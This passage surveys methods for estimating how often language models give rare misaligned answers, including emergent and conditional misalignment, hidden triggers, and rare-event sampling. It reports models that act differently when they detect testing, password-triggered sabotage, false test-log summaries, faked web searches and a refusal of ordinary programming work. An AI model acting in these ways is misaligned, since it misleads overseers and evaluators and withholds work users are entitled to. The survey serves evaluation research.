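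The table shows the highest of 25 noisy estimates, which tends to be too high. However, Angell and colleagues also sampled answers to the worst rewordings directly, and the results agreed with the estimates. The smallest numbers are less certain, because checking a probability of 1 in 7.7 million by direct sampling would take about 23 million answers. The judge may also contribute to the differences between wordings, since it reads the request together with the answer. In a second example, the worst rewording got harmful answers less often, about 0.15% of the time from Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B and 14% of the time from Qwen2.5-7B. For Llama-3.1-8B, that was still about 10,000 times the estimate for the original wording.

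Users do not all use the benchmark's wording. Suppose they were equally likely to use any of the 26 versions of the request in the table, and that Qwen2.5-7B had a probability of 1 in 5,000 on every version except the worst. The average would be about 1.75%, almost 90 times the rate for the original wording, and nearly all of it would come from the worst version. A very precise estimate for one wording can therefore be a poor estimate for the request across all its wordings.

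### When is it reasonable to choose revealing questions?

Choosing revealing questions is reasonable when the aim is to show that a behaviour exists. One question can be enough if the answers are clearly misaligned and unrelated to the training task, and the original model does not give such answers too. If all 1,000 answers sampled from the original model are acceptable, its rate of misaligned answers to that question is probably below 0.3%, so a rate of 20% after fine-tuning is a real change. A tester who found the question by trying many others should ask it again and read the new answers, because a long search will also turn up questions that stood out only because of chance or judging errors.

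Revealing questions also help measure whether a change to a model works. Suppose a new training method halves the rate of misaligned answers. On questions with an initial rate of 20%, a tester needs about 200 answers before the change and 200 after it for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. If the initial rate is 0.2%, the tester needs more than 23,000 each time. But the improvement may apply only to the chosen questions, so the tester should also try new ones. Comparing different models is harder, because questions chosen for their effect on GPT-4o may miss the ways another model misbehaves.

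To estimate how often users will get misaligned answers, a tester also needs to know how often users ask questions like the eight selected ones. If 1% of conversations contained one such question, and 20% of the answers to these questions were misaligned, 0.2% of all conversations would contain a misaligned answer from these questions alone. The total rate could be much higher if other questions also led to misaligned answers. Betley and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may not predict how much harm a model would cause in practice.

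## Can any set of prompts stand for all possible prompts?

A random sample of a company's traffic can represent that traffic, within the error bars described earlier. No sample can represent all possible prompts in the same way, because there is no defined probability for each prompt. To draw conclusions about prompts outside the sampled traffic, a tester has to assume that the model behaves similarly there. Recent experiments on emergent misalignment show that this assumption can fail badly.

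### The number of possible prompts

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are 50,257^10, or about 10^47, different strings of ten tokens. A tester who had sent a billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have tried less than one in 10^20. For strings of 1,000 tokens, or about 750 words of English, there are about 10^4,701 possibilities.

Real prompts are often longer still. Besides the user's latest message, the model may receive the developer's instructions, earlier messages, attached files and the results of searches or commands, and any of these can change the answer. An agent also shapes its own later prompts, because each action affects what it reads next.

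Any given model can accept only a finite number of prompts, because its context window (the maximum number of tokens it can process at once) limits their length. Without such a limit, every prompt could not have the same probability. Probabilities must add up to 1, but infinitely many equal probabilities add up to either zero or infinity.

If prompt length is limited, a uniform distribution over prompts exists but is useless for testing. Strings of the maximum length outnumber all shorter strings combined by about 50,000 to one, so almost every draw would fill the context window with random tokens, and the test would measure how the model responds to gibberish.

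### A failure rate needs a prompt distribution

A model's rate of misbehaviour is therefore defined only for a particular distribution of prompts. Zhao (2026) argues in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that a model's reliability depends on who is using it. For example, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. Someone who sent nine requests like the first set for every one like the second would get a wrong answer 13% of the time, compared with 41% for someone with the opposite mix.

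These scores come from *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025). The paper had no data on real use, so it weighted each subject by the size of its benchmark datasets. Its overall figures therefore depend partly on how many questions each benchmark happens to contain.

The number of bad prompts a tester finds does not measure how often a model will fail in use. Zhao cites a study of nine IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Over 50 years, removing 100 such faults would prevent one failure, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten.

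*Lumos* (2025), a system for certifying language models, includes the prompt distribution in each claim it certifies. For example, it might certify that a response is safe with probability at least 0.99 for prompts from a specified distribution of requests likely to cause harm. It draws prompts independently from that distribution and calculates a confidence interval from the results.

Testers would still need to draw prompts at random even if they knew exactly how a model behaves on each prompt they tested. *BEAVER* (2025) describes a method that calculates guaranteed limits on a model's behaviour for each prompt, but its conclusions about a whole distribution of prompts are still statistical because they depend on which prompts the tester drew. In one test, a prompt counted as risky if the model had more than a 10% chance of revealing an address from the leaked Enron data. The confidence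 intervals for the five models overlapped, so the test could not show that any model leaked less than the others.

### Two models with the same test results

For any finite test, there could be a model that behaves well on every tested prompt and badly on all the others. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, turns this into a theorem with three assumptions:

- the tester observes only a finite set of interactions;
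- models can respond to cues that distinguish the test from ordinary use;
- two models exist that behave identically in every tested interaction but differently elsewhere.

The test results then have the same probabilities for both models, so no analysis of them can tell the models apart, however many times the test is repeated.

The theorem adds little to its assumption that two such models exist, and the proof would work without the assumption about cues. Experiments are needed to show whether training produces such models. Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B to comply when the prompt explicitly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently when the same purpose was only implied. This shows that someone can build such a model on purpose with ordinary training methods, but not how often one arises by accident.

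The problem can arise without any intent to deceive, as an invented example in the same paper shows. An agent has to cross a grid without stepping in lava. All 1,000 test layouts have blue guardrails around the bridge, but only half of the layouts in real use do. An agent that has learned to follow the guardrails passes every test and then fails in half of real cases. By the 3/n rule, 1,000 clean results give an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. That bound is correct for layouts with guardrails, but the failure rate in real use is more than 160 times higher. A model that recognises tests and behaves better in them would produce the same pattern.

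Some guarantees for untested prompts come from constraining the model instead of testing it. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) defines a certificate that keeps the probability of each off-topic text below a known limit for every possible prompt, including prompts an attacker chooses. But the limit applies to each text separately, and there are so many off-topic texts that their combined probability could still be high.

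### Misalignment that standard questions miss

Further training can appear to remove emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested three such mitigations with the eight selected questions described earlier, sampling 100 answers per question at T = 1. All three reduced misaligned answers to the plain questions, often to almost zero. But when the prompt resembled the training data, broad misbehaviour returned, including on subjects unrelated to that data. The researchers call this conditional misalignment.

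One mitigation is to mix the bad training examples with harmless ones. The researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest for harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the prompt had the user feeling bored on a fishing trip instead of on a road trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

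Another mitigation is to train the model on harmless conversations after the bad data. The third, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to the bad training examples, such as a request for obviously wrong answers, so that the bad behaviour seems expected. Ideally, the model then learns to behave badly only when given that instruction.

| Model and training data | Cue in the prompt | Misaligned without cue | Misaligned with cue |
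|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | Answer as a Python string | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1: same mixture | Answer as a Python string | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o: insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | Answer as a Python string | near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1: wrong trivia answers with an inoculation prompt | The inoculation prompt | near 0% | 21.6% |
| GPT-4.1: insecure code requested for teaching | The answer is for a class | near 0% | 7.1% |

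The cues alone do not explain these results. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers when asked for a Python string, and GPT-4.1 trained on secure code gave almost none when told that the answer was for a class.

Betley and colleagues had earlier found no similar misbehaviour in a comparison group of models trained on insecure code meant for teaching. Given the last row of the table, that still looks right for GPT-4o, which gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time with the classroom cue, but not for GPT-4.1.

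The evidence is strongest for mixing and weakest for later training on harmless chats. A rate of 0.41% is about ten misaligned answers out of 2,400 (800 from each of three trained models), and most of the eight questions produced few or none. The mitigations also helped somewhat even when the cue was present. Without mitigation, GPT-4o trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 65% of the time when the prompts evoked a coding context.

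Some cues would be very hard to guess. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 learned from the bad data to answer as Hitler when a question came in a special format, and the inoculation prompt was an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Without such an instruction at test time, most of the trained copies rarely or never claimed to be Hitler. But an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters often brought the behaviour back. With an instruction to be funny when roleplaying, some copies never claimed to be Hitler and others did up to 90% of the time, although the copies differed only in their random training seed.

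These were small fine-tuning experiments, but Dubiński and colleagues also cite a 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues that used a more realistic training process. In that study, safety training on chats removed misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests of agents. A tester who used only chats would have concluded that the training had worked.

### How many prompts would reveal a hidden trigger?

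Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how large an error a tester can make about a model that is unsafe only in a hidden context, such as a request for a Python string. Test prompts fall into that context with probability ε and deployment prompts with probability δ. The chance that none of m independent test prompts falls into it is (1 − ε)^m, or about 90% when mε is 0.1, 37% when it is 1 and 5% when it is 3. According to the abstract, tests with mε of order one cannot estimate the risk reliably. That is fair for values well below 1, but at mε = 1 there is still a 63% chance that at least one test prompt falls into the hidden context.

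Suppose ε is one in 10,000, the tester sends 1,000 prompts, and the hidden context makes up 20% of real use. An unsafe model that always fails in that context has a failure rate of 20%, and a safe model has a rate of zero. In 90% of tests, the unsafe model behaves exactly as the safe one would. Whatever failure rate the tester then reports, the errors for the two models add up to at least 20 percentage points, so the average error is at least 10 points in those tests and at least 9 points overall.

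Srivastava derives a general lower bound on the expected error for whichever of the two models is harder to assess:

(δL / 4) × (1 − ε)^m

Here L is the difference between the failure rates inside and outside the hidden context. In the example, the formula gives 4.5 points, half of what the direct argument gives, because one step in the derivation is looser than it needs to be.

The number of prompts needed to find the failure depends on ε, but the harm depends on δ, which is how common the hidden context is in real use. The test does not measure δ, even when it finds the failure. However, if the test prompts are a random sample of deployment traffic, ε and δ are equal, so a failure that the test is likely to miss is also rare in use.

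The theorem also assumes that the hidden context leaves no trace in the model's other answers. If it did, a tester could use earlier answers to choose each new prompt. Srivastava has a second bound for this adaptive questioning, (εL / 4) × (1 − mε), but in the example it is only about 0.002 percentage points. The proof scatters the trigger prompts at random, so no strategy for choosing prompts is better than any other. On average, this also makes the hidden context as rare in use as in the test, so the result does not show that an adaptive tester would miss a failure that affects 20% of real use. Real triggers usually have some structure, and a tester who gets one strange answer to a question about code can ask more questions about code.

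A trigger that defeats adaptive questioning has to be secret. Suppose a model misbehaves only when the prompt contains a long random password, and every deployment prompt contains it. A tester who doesn't know the password has practically no chance of guessing it. Srivastava proves a similar result with trapdoor functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse without secret information. Unlike the password example, that proof relies on a standard but unproven cryptographic assumption and on the tester being unable to compute the function. Both cases involve sabotage by someone who controls the model and its deployment prompts, so they have little bearing on ordinary users.

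Access to the model's internals could help a tester detect when the model is in the hidden context. Srivastava gives a formula for the number of samples needed when the detector is imperfect. With a detector that is right 90% of the time, estimating the failure rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 62,000 deployment prompts and as many test prompts. But a tester who has deployment prompts could send them to the model and judge the answers directly, which would take about 740 prompts.

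The proof also contains an error in its correction for the detector's mistakes. Suppose the hidden context makes up 10% of the sample, and the model always fails in it and never elsewhere. With the same detector, the corrected failure rate for the hidden context is 56%, when it should be 100%. Internal access may still help, but this theorem does not establish how much.

### Do similar prompts get similar behaviour?

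These bounds concern the worst possible models, and Srivastava acknowledges that typical trained models may not be like them. A real model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so what it learns from some prompts usually carries over to similar ones. If behaviour changes little between similar prompts, a modest number of tests can cover a large region of the prompt space.

Some experiments support this. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) measured how often models put protecting one subject ahead of the wider consequences. Another model reworded 262 of the prompts, and four models answered each new version four times. None of the four models showed a statistically reliable change in its average behaviour.

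However, stable averages can hide changes on individual prompts. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tested models on requests that could serve either harmless or harmful purposes, using five paraphrases of each. On average, all five answers were safe for 53% of requests, all five were unsafe for 21%, and the answers were mixed for 25%. Random sampling may explain some of this variation, but it cannot explain the differences between Angell and colleagues' estimates, which changed by several orders of magnitude with the wording. The assumption of similar behaviour seems least reliable for requests where the model is about equally likely to give a safe or an unsafe answer.

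Testers also cannot easily know which prompts a model treats as similar. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, it called the sum incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused an ordinary programming request, apparently because it contained words such as "invoice" and "voucher". The researchers attribute these errors to the way developers assemble training data from separate collections, each with its own style and purpose. A model can then learn to connect a behaviour with a collection's style when the developers meant to connect it with the purpose.

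Yet such failures were fairly stable under small changes of wording. Murray and colleagues made 20 variations of each of the top 45 prompts from each of their searches for failures, and sampled 100 answers to each variation. In most of these experiments, the average failure rate was still in the tens of per cent, only slightly lower than for the original prompts. Similar prompts produced similar behaviour, but the features that mattered were often ones a person would overlook. This is also true of conditional misalignment. A model trained on poisonous fish recipes behaves differently when asked about a fishing trip than when asked about a road trip, though most people would consider the two much the same.

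### Prompts drawn from real use

Sampling test prompts from deployment traffic avoids having to judge which prompts are similar. Santos-Grueiro shows that a model's behaviour can differ between testing and use only to the extent that its inputs reveal whether it is being tested. Test inputs drawn from the same distribution as real ones do not reveal this.

The closest substitute for an unreleased model's future traffic is its predecessor's traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took the beginnings of real ChatGPT conversations and had a newer OpenAI model write the next answer. To measure the effect of changes in traffic, they compared how GPT-5.4 answered conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment and from its own. Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the change in conversations alone would have made the forecast wrong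 by a factor of at most about 2.5.

Forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent traffic. Ordinary chat therefore seems to change slowly enough for even much older prompts to be a useful guide.

The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in forecasting how often the model would use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had performed a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this gap to differences between the simulated and real environments, so a test needs realistic tools as well as realistic prompts.

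A sample of traffic also gives no information about the uses it leaves out. The ChatGPT sample excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files, and requests that developers sent through OpenAI's programming interface. It could not include uses that would require a more capable model or a new tool.

If a share τ of deployment prompts comes from new kinds of use and the rest follow the tested distribution, the failure rate can exceed the tested rate by at most τ. After 1,000 clean answers to randomly drawn prompts, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. If 1% of later use is new, the bound rises to about 1.3%. That may be acceptable for an ordinary error, but if a harm should occur less than once in a million uses, new kinds of use making up just 0.01% of traffic could add failures at up to a hundred times that rate.

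Failures can also change the traffic. A prompt that makes up one in 10 million requests during testing will almost certainly be missing from a sample of 1,000. But if someone posts a striking answer to it online and thousands of people try the prompt, it could make up one in 1,000 requests the next day.

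## How can the probability of a rare answer to one prompt be estimated?

Suppose a model gives a misaligned answer to a certain prompt once in a million draws. A tester who only samples answers needs about three million for a 95% chance of seeing one failure, and about 100 million to estimate the rate with a standard error of 10% of its value. Several methods need far fewer samples. Some use the probabilities that the model computes while generating an answer, and others make the failure more common and then correct the estimate for that change. Nearly all of them require more access to the model than an ordinary user has.

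### Reading the probability without sampling

The method that takes the least compute is to calculate the probability of one specific answer without sampling. The tester writes out a misaligned answer, runs the model once on the prompt followed by that answer, and multiplies the probabilities of the answer's tokens. This gives the exact probability of that wording, even if it is one in a trillion.

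Betley and colleagues used two shortcuts of this kind to track emergent misalignment during training. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt offers an aligned and a misaligned option in random order, and they recorded the log-probability of the misaligned option's letter. In the pivotal-token format, they supplied the start of an answer up to the word that decides its meaning. In one example, the user has had enough of their husband, and the answer begins "You could consider hiring a", where the next word can be "therapist" or "hitman".

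Betley and colleagues measured the log-probabilities of misaligned choices in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B after every ten steps of training on secure or insecure code. The log-probabilities changed rapidly in both groups of models at first, and the groups could be told apart after about 40 steps. From then on, the probability of misaligned choices kept rising in the models trained on insecure code, but levelled off or fell in the others. Sampling can miss such changes, because even a rise from one in a million to one in 10,000 would usually not show up in 1,000 answers.

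Neither format gives the elicitation probability. If the model starts its answer with the opening above once in 10,000 draws, and then continues with "hitman" 1% of the time, the probability of the whole phrase is one in a million. But the model might also recommend violence in thousands of other wordings, so the elicitation probability could be far higher. A multiple-choice prompt, unlike an ordinary user's, already contains the misaligned option. Both formats are better suited to comparing stages of training than to predicting how often users will see a failure.

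When a single word defines the failure, the tester can cover every wording that contains it. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, sample ordinary texts and, at each position, read the probability that the target token v comes next. They add these up until the token appears or the text ends:

estimate = Σ P(v | prompt and tokens so far), over all positions before v has appeared

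The average of this sum over many texts equals the probability that the token appears at least once. Every text contributes to the estimate, even though almost none contains the token. With about a million texts, Yang and colleagues estimated a probability of four in a billion with a standard error of 0.74%. Reaching the same precision by counting occurrences would have taken nearly five trillion texts. But few misaligned outputs depend on one word, and a judge usually has to read the whole answer.

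### Importance sampling

Importance sampling works with any judge. The tester draws answers from an altered model that fails often, called the proposal model, and gives each failure a weight to correct for the alteration. Let P(y) be the original model's probability of answer y, Q(y) the proposal model's probability of the same answer, and h(y) equal 1 if the judge flags it and 0 otherwise. The elicitation probability is

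p = Σ P(y) h(y) = Σ Q(y) × [P(y) / Q(y)] × h(y)

The sums run over all possible answers. Multiplying and dividing by Q(y) leaves p unchanged but expresses it as an average over the proposal model's answers. The tester samples answers from the proposal model, scores each flagged answer by its weight, P(y)/Q(y), and every other answer as 0, and takes the mean. The estimate is correct on average as long as the proposal model can produce every failure that the original model can.

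Take the false summaries of the test log, which make up ten in 10,000 answers. Suppose eight of the ten put the failed check in a list of passes and two state that every check passed. Two possible proposal models both give false summaries half the time:

| Summary | Original model | Balanced proposal | Weight | Lopsided proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed check in list of passes | 0.0008 | 0.4 | 0.002 | 0.499 | 0.0016 |
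| "Every check passed" | 0.0002 | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.2 |
| Accurate | 0.999 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |

A sample of 100 answers from the balanced proposal contains about 50 false summaries, each with a weight of 0.002, so the estimate is about 50 × 0.002 / 100 = 0.001, the true probability. The standard error is 10% of that value. Plain sampling would need about 100,000 answers to match that precision.

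The lopsided proposal is much less reliable. In 90% of samples of 100 answers, the claim that every check passed never appears, and the estimate is close to 0.0008. When the claim appears once, its weight of 0.2 raises the estimate to about 0.0028. The average over many repetitions is still 0.001, but the standard error of a single estimate is 63% of that average.

Yang and colleagues separate the two sources of error in a formula. For N answers from a proposal model that fails with probability r, the variance of the estimate, divided by p², is

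(1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

D measures how unevenly the proposal model raises the probabilities of different failures. It is zero for the balanced proposal, which makes both kinds of false summary 500 times as likely, and about 20 for the lopsided one. A perfect proposal model would fail every time and keep the failures in their original proportions. Every weight would then equal p, so a single answer would be enough to find p, but building such a model requires already knowing p.

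### A steered proposal model

Angell and colleagues make their proposal model by steering the original model, which means changing its internal activations while it runs, without retraining it. Stronger steering produces more harmful answers but also moves the proposal model further from the original, which makes the weights more uneven. To limit this, they can blend the proposal model's token probabilities with the original model's, or switch to the original model after the first part of the answer. They try many combinations of these settings on a tenth of the requests, estimate which combination will give the least variable results, and use it for all the requests.

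They tested the method on the same 313 harmful requests and five models for which they had already sampled 10,000 ordinary answers per request. With 1,000 answers from the proposal model, most estimates agreed well with those from the larger sample. Importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than plain sampling for the same accuracy. It could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers, whereas plain sampling with 500 answers has a 95% chance of missing the rare answer entirely.

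The comparison is weak for the rarest failures. A request with one flagged answer in 10,000 has a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. The comparison also excludes requests with no flagged answers in the larger sample. Only about a tenth of requests with a true probability of 1 in 100,000 would remain, and their reference values would be at least ten times too high. This experiment therefore cannot show whether the method works for probabilities below 1 in 10,000.

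The researchers also tested two kinds of misaligned answer to harmless requests, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts), using 20 leading questions for each on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. One sycophancy question came from a user who calls nine-to-five work outdated and asks the model to agree. One hallucination question was about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, which does not exist. Some of Llama's answers reported no information about the animal, while others gave a Latin name and a habitat. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, which was rarer. The questions were likely to bring out these behaviours, which would have been too rare on a typical harmless prompt for the researchers to check their estimates.

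The judge's false flags can distort a small weighted sample as well as a very large one. An accurate summary of the test log has a weight of about 2 in the table above, so wrongly flagging one such summary among 100 answers would raise the estimate from 0.001 to 0.021. A tester should therefore read the flagged answers with the largest weights before trusting the result.

### Why long answers make the weights unstable

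An answer's weight is the product of its token ratios, where each ratio is the original model's probability of the token divided by the proposal model's. Small differences between the models accumulate, so a ratio of 1.02 at every token of a 500-token answer gives a weight of 1.02^500, or about 20,000. One such answer can outweigh all the others in the sample, and a sample that contains none will give an estimate that is too low. Letting the original model take over partway through an answer helps because every later ratio is exactly 1.

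Yang and colleagues tackle the problem by training the proposal model, a method they call Iterative Unalignment. They start with a copy of the original model and adjust its parameters to make the rare event more common. Because the event almost never occurs at first, the training needs another signal. When the event is the appearance of a certain word, they reward the copy for giving that word a higher probability at every position, whether or not the word is sampled. They also penalise the copy for departing from the original model's token probabilities, and increase this penalty when the weights of recent samples become too uneven.

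They tested the method on 319 events, using GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million parameters, and Gemma-2, with about 2.6 billion. Most of the events were the appearance of a single word in a text of 10 to 50 tokens, and the rarest had a probability of about one in a billion. The formula for single words supplied accurate reference values. The table shows some results for ten-token texts from GPT-2, with enough samples for 95% of estimates to be within a factor of ten of the true probability:

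| Event | Probability | Samples, plain | Samples, trained proposal | Saving in computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rare word (average over ten words) | 1 to 10 in 100 million | 87 million | 349 | 1,750-fold |
| "the", "was", "connect", in that order | 1.3 in a million | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35-fold |
| The same three words in any order | 3.7 in a million | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11-fold |
| "the", "was", "and", in that order | 0.26% | 1,156 | 96 | None (59 times slower) |

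The last column includes the computation used for training, which can exceed the savings when the event is fairly common. For single words with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, the average saving on GPT-2 was more than 800-fold at all three text lengths and every level of accuracy shown. The saving was much smaller for combinations of words. Three words in any order were harder than three in a fixed order because the proposal model had to cover every ordering. Gemma-2 needed about four times as many samples as GPT-2 for single words of similar rarity.

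These are the rarest events for which anyone has checked an estimator of this kind, but they are much simpler than misaligned outputs. The texts are only 50 tokens long, and a tester can tell whether one contains a word without a judge. For a complex failure, the tester would also have to find a suitable training signal. If the failure is that an agent gains permissions it should not have and then deletes important data, Yang and colleagues suggest rewarding the delete command, because the failure cannot happen without it. This signal may also reward harmless attempts, but those only waste samples. A signal that covers just some of the ways to fail is worse, because training may make the other ways even rarer in the proposal model.

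### Finding rare answers by rewriting

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use Markov chain Monte Carlo instead of building a proposal model. This family of methods explores a distribution through a long series of small random changes. The program cuts an existing answer at a random point and has the model write a new ending. It keeps the new version if it scores higher on the property of interest. It sometimes keeps a lower-scoring version too, but less often when the drop is large.

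After many steps, the process produces each answer with a probability proportional to its original probability times a known function of its score. High-scoring answers are therefore more common than in ordinary samples, but the researchers can correct for this because they know the function. They run the process with several strengths of preference for high scores, then combine the results with ordinary samples to recover the original probabilities.

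The tests used TinyStories-8M, a model with about eight million parameters trained on simple children's stories. Dorman and colleagues measured how often it wrote text that was hard to read, by a standard formula based on word and sentence length. With about the same number of generated tokens, their method could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than plain sampling could. Some of the estimates for the rarest texts still changed by nearly their own size when the runs were doubled in length, so they are probably right only to the nearest power of ten. Many of the texts with extreme scores contained one syllable repeated dozens of times. The formula counts a very long string of letters as a difficult word, so a tester who looked only at the scores would have misunderstood what the model was doing.

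Yang and colleagues compared this method with their own on five single-word events in ten-token texts from GPT-2. They allowed it 1.38 times as much computation by their accounting:

| Reference probability | Iterative Unalignment | Markov chain Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|
| 6.2 in 10,000 | 6.2 in 10,000 | 6.0 in 10,000 |
| 11 in a million | 7.5 in a million | 7.4 in a million |
| 1.8 in a million | 2.4 in a million | 0 |
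| 1.2 in 10 million | 0.9 in 10 million | 0 |
| 1.4 in 100 million | 1.3 in 100 million | 0 |

For the three rarest words, the rewriting process never produced the word. Yang and colleagues note that this can happen even when the process passes the usual checks for having run long enough. They did not tune the competing method for each event, so a better schedule might have found some of these words. The method also depends on a score that rises gradually as an answer gets closer to failing, because a yes-or-no score gives it no direction until it finds a failure by chance.

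### Extrapolating from a worse-behaved model

Pernice and Aranguri, of MIT and the AI company Goodfire, use a second version of the model that fails often, but do not calculate weights. In their method, logit path extrapolation, they blend the logits of the two versions at every token:

blended logit = α × (original logit) + (1 − α) × (worse model's logit)

At α = 1 this is the original model, and at α = 0 it is the worse-behaved one. The failure rate is measured at several values of α where failures are common enough to count but occur less than 50% of the time. In experiments, the logarithm of the failure rate fell roughly in a straight line as α increased, so the line is extended to α = 1 to estimate the original model's failure rate.

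For example, if the failure rate is 10% at α = 0.5 and 1% at α = 0.7, it falls tenfold for every 0.2 increase in α. The predicted rate at α = 1 is then about 0.03%. The prediction is sensitive to small errors in the measured rates. With 100 answers at each point, the second measured rate could easily be 2% instead of 1%, which would raise the prediction almost sixfold to 0.18%. Using more values of α reduces this error.

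Pernice and Aranguri tested the method on Qwen 3 4B with 200 harmful requests. Among the requests that had received no compliant answer in 100 attempts, they tried to predict which would receive at least one in 100,000. Their method predicted this as well as plain sampling did, but needed up to 30 times fewer answers.

This test measures only how well a method ranks prompts. Multiplying every estimate by 100 would not change the score, so the result does not show that the predicted probabilities are accurate. The method also beat a version of importance sampling that used the worse-behaved model directly as the proposal. That version had none of the adjustments that Angell and colleagues use to keep the weights even, so the comparison does not show which method is better when each is at its best.

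The method works with any pass-or-fail test, including a conversation of several turns, and long answers cause no problem with weights. But its accuracy depends on the line staying straight where nobody has measured it. If the true curve bends near α = 1, drawing more answers at lower values of α will only make the wrong prediction more precise. In importance sampling, drawing more answers eventually corrects the estimate if the proposal model can produce every failure.

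### A guaranteed lower bound

All possible answers to a prompt form a tree, in which each branch adds one token and has a known probability. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, explore part of this tree and add up the probabilities of the harmful branches they find. If they find two separate harmful branches with probabilities of 3 in 100,000 and 1 in 100,000, the probability of a harmful answer is at least 4 in 100,000. Unexplored branches can only increase this total, so it is a lower bound. The search favours branches that are fairly probable and whose internal activations resemble those of harmful answers. If it chooses branches poorly, the bound is lower but still valid.

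The guarantee requires that a partial answer, once flagged, stays harmful however it continues. Most of the experiments met this condition by using a list of forbidden words as the judge. An ordinary judge might not meet it, because an answer can begin with a false statement and then correct it. Answers that the judge wrongly flags also count towards the bound, and the bound applies only to the sampling settings used. Nazeri and colleagues used top-k sampling with k set to 10 or 20, so their bounds may be too high for the same model without top-k truncation.

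With a budget of 1,000 tokens per test, the method often found a positive lower bound on the failure rate where plain sampling found no failures. For a question to Llama-3.2-3B about robbing a bank, the lower bound at T = 0.4 was 1.3 in a million. The upper bound, which still had to come from sampling, was 10%, so the true rate could have been anywhere between the two.

The lower bound can also be extremely loose, so a tiny bound is not evidence that a failure is rare. When Nazeri and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B for tools to break into a neighbour's Wi-Fi, 4.7% of sampled answers at T = 1 contained a forbidden word, but the tree method's guaranteed lower bound was about 5 in 10^16. Ordinary sampling gave a lower bound of 0.6% with 95% confidence, which is far more informative despite the small chance of error. The tree method is most useful for showing that a failure is possible and finding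 an example of it.

### Failures that the method never finds

The methods differ in the access they require and in how far researchers have checked them:

| Method | Access needed | Rarest probability checked | Effect of missing one kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a fixed answer | Token probabilities | Exact for that wording | Leaves out all other wordings |
| Steered proposal (Angell and colleagues) | Model parameters | About 1 in 10,000 | Estimate usually too low |
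| Iterative Unalignment (Yang and colleagues) | Model parameters, and training for each event | About 1 in a billion, for single words | Estimate usually too low |
| Markov chain Monte Carlo (Dorman and colleagues) | New endings for partial answers, and a graded score | About 1 in 100,000, for single words | Estimate too low, or zero |
| Logit path extrapolation (Pernice and Aranguri) | Logits of two versions of the model | Only the ranking of prompts | Prediction can be far too low |
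| Partial tree (Nazeri and colleagues) | Token probabilities and activations | Needs no check, but can be very loose | Lower bound stays valid but gets looser |

The company that runs a model could use all of these methods, but a tester who receives only finished answers from its service has to rely on plain sampling.

When a method overlooks one kind of failure, its results usually don't show the omission. Suppose the original model gives ten false summaries of the test log per 10,000 answers, and eight of them claim that every check passed. If a proposal model often puts the failed check in a list of passes but never claims that every check passed, the estimate will settle at 0.0002 instead of 0.001. More samples will narrow the error bars around the wrong number. Yang and colleagues warn that the weights in a sample can also look stable because the sample is missing the answers with the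 largest weights, which are the ones the proposal model is least likely to produce.

Extrapolation can go wrong in a similar way. One kind of failure might be common in the worse-behaved model and fall to one in a million in the original, while another stays at one in 10,000 in every blend. At the values of α where failures are common, almost all are the first kind, so the fitted line predicts a failure rate of one in a million for the original model, which is 100 times too low.

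If the tester draws some of the answers from the original model, importance sampling is again guaranteed to be correct on average. If a tenth of the answers come from the original model and the tester calculates the weights from the combined distribution, no weight can exceed 10. But the overlooked claim about the test log would still appear only about once in 12,500 answers, so a sample of 1,000 would probably not include it.

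Plain samples can at least put an upper bound on the probability of failures that the proposal model misses. If 10,000 plain samples contain no failures, the 95% upper bound is 0.03%. An importance-sampling estimate of one in a million doesn't lower that bound unless the tester has good reason to think the proposal model covers every important kind of failure. A second proposal model, built differently, can provide some evidence of coverage. If one estimate is clearly lower than the other, its proposal model has probably missed failures that the other one found.

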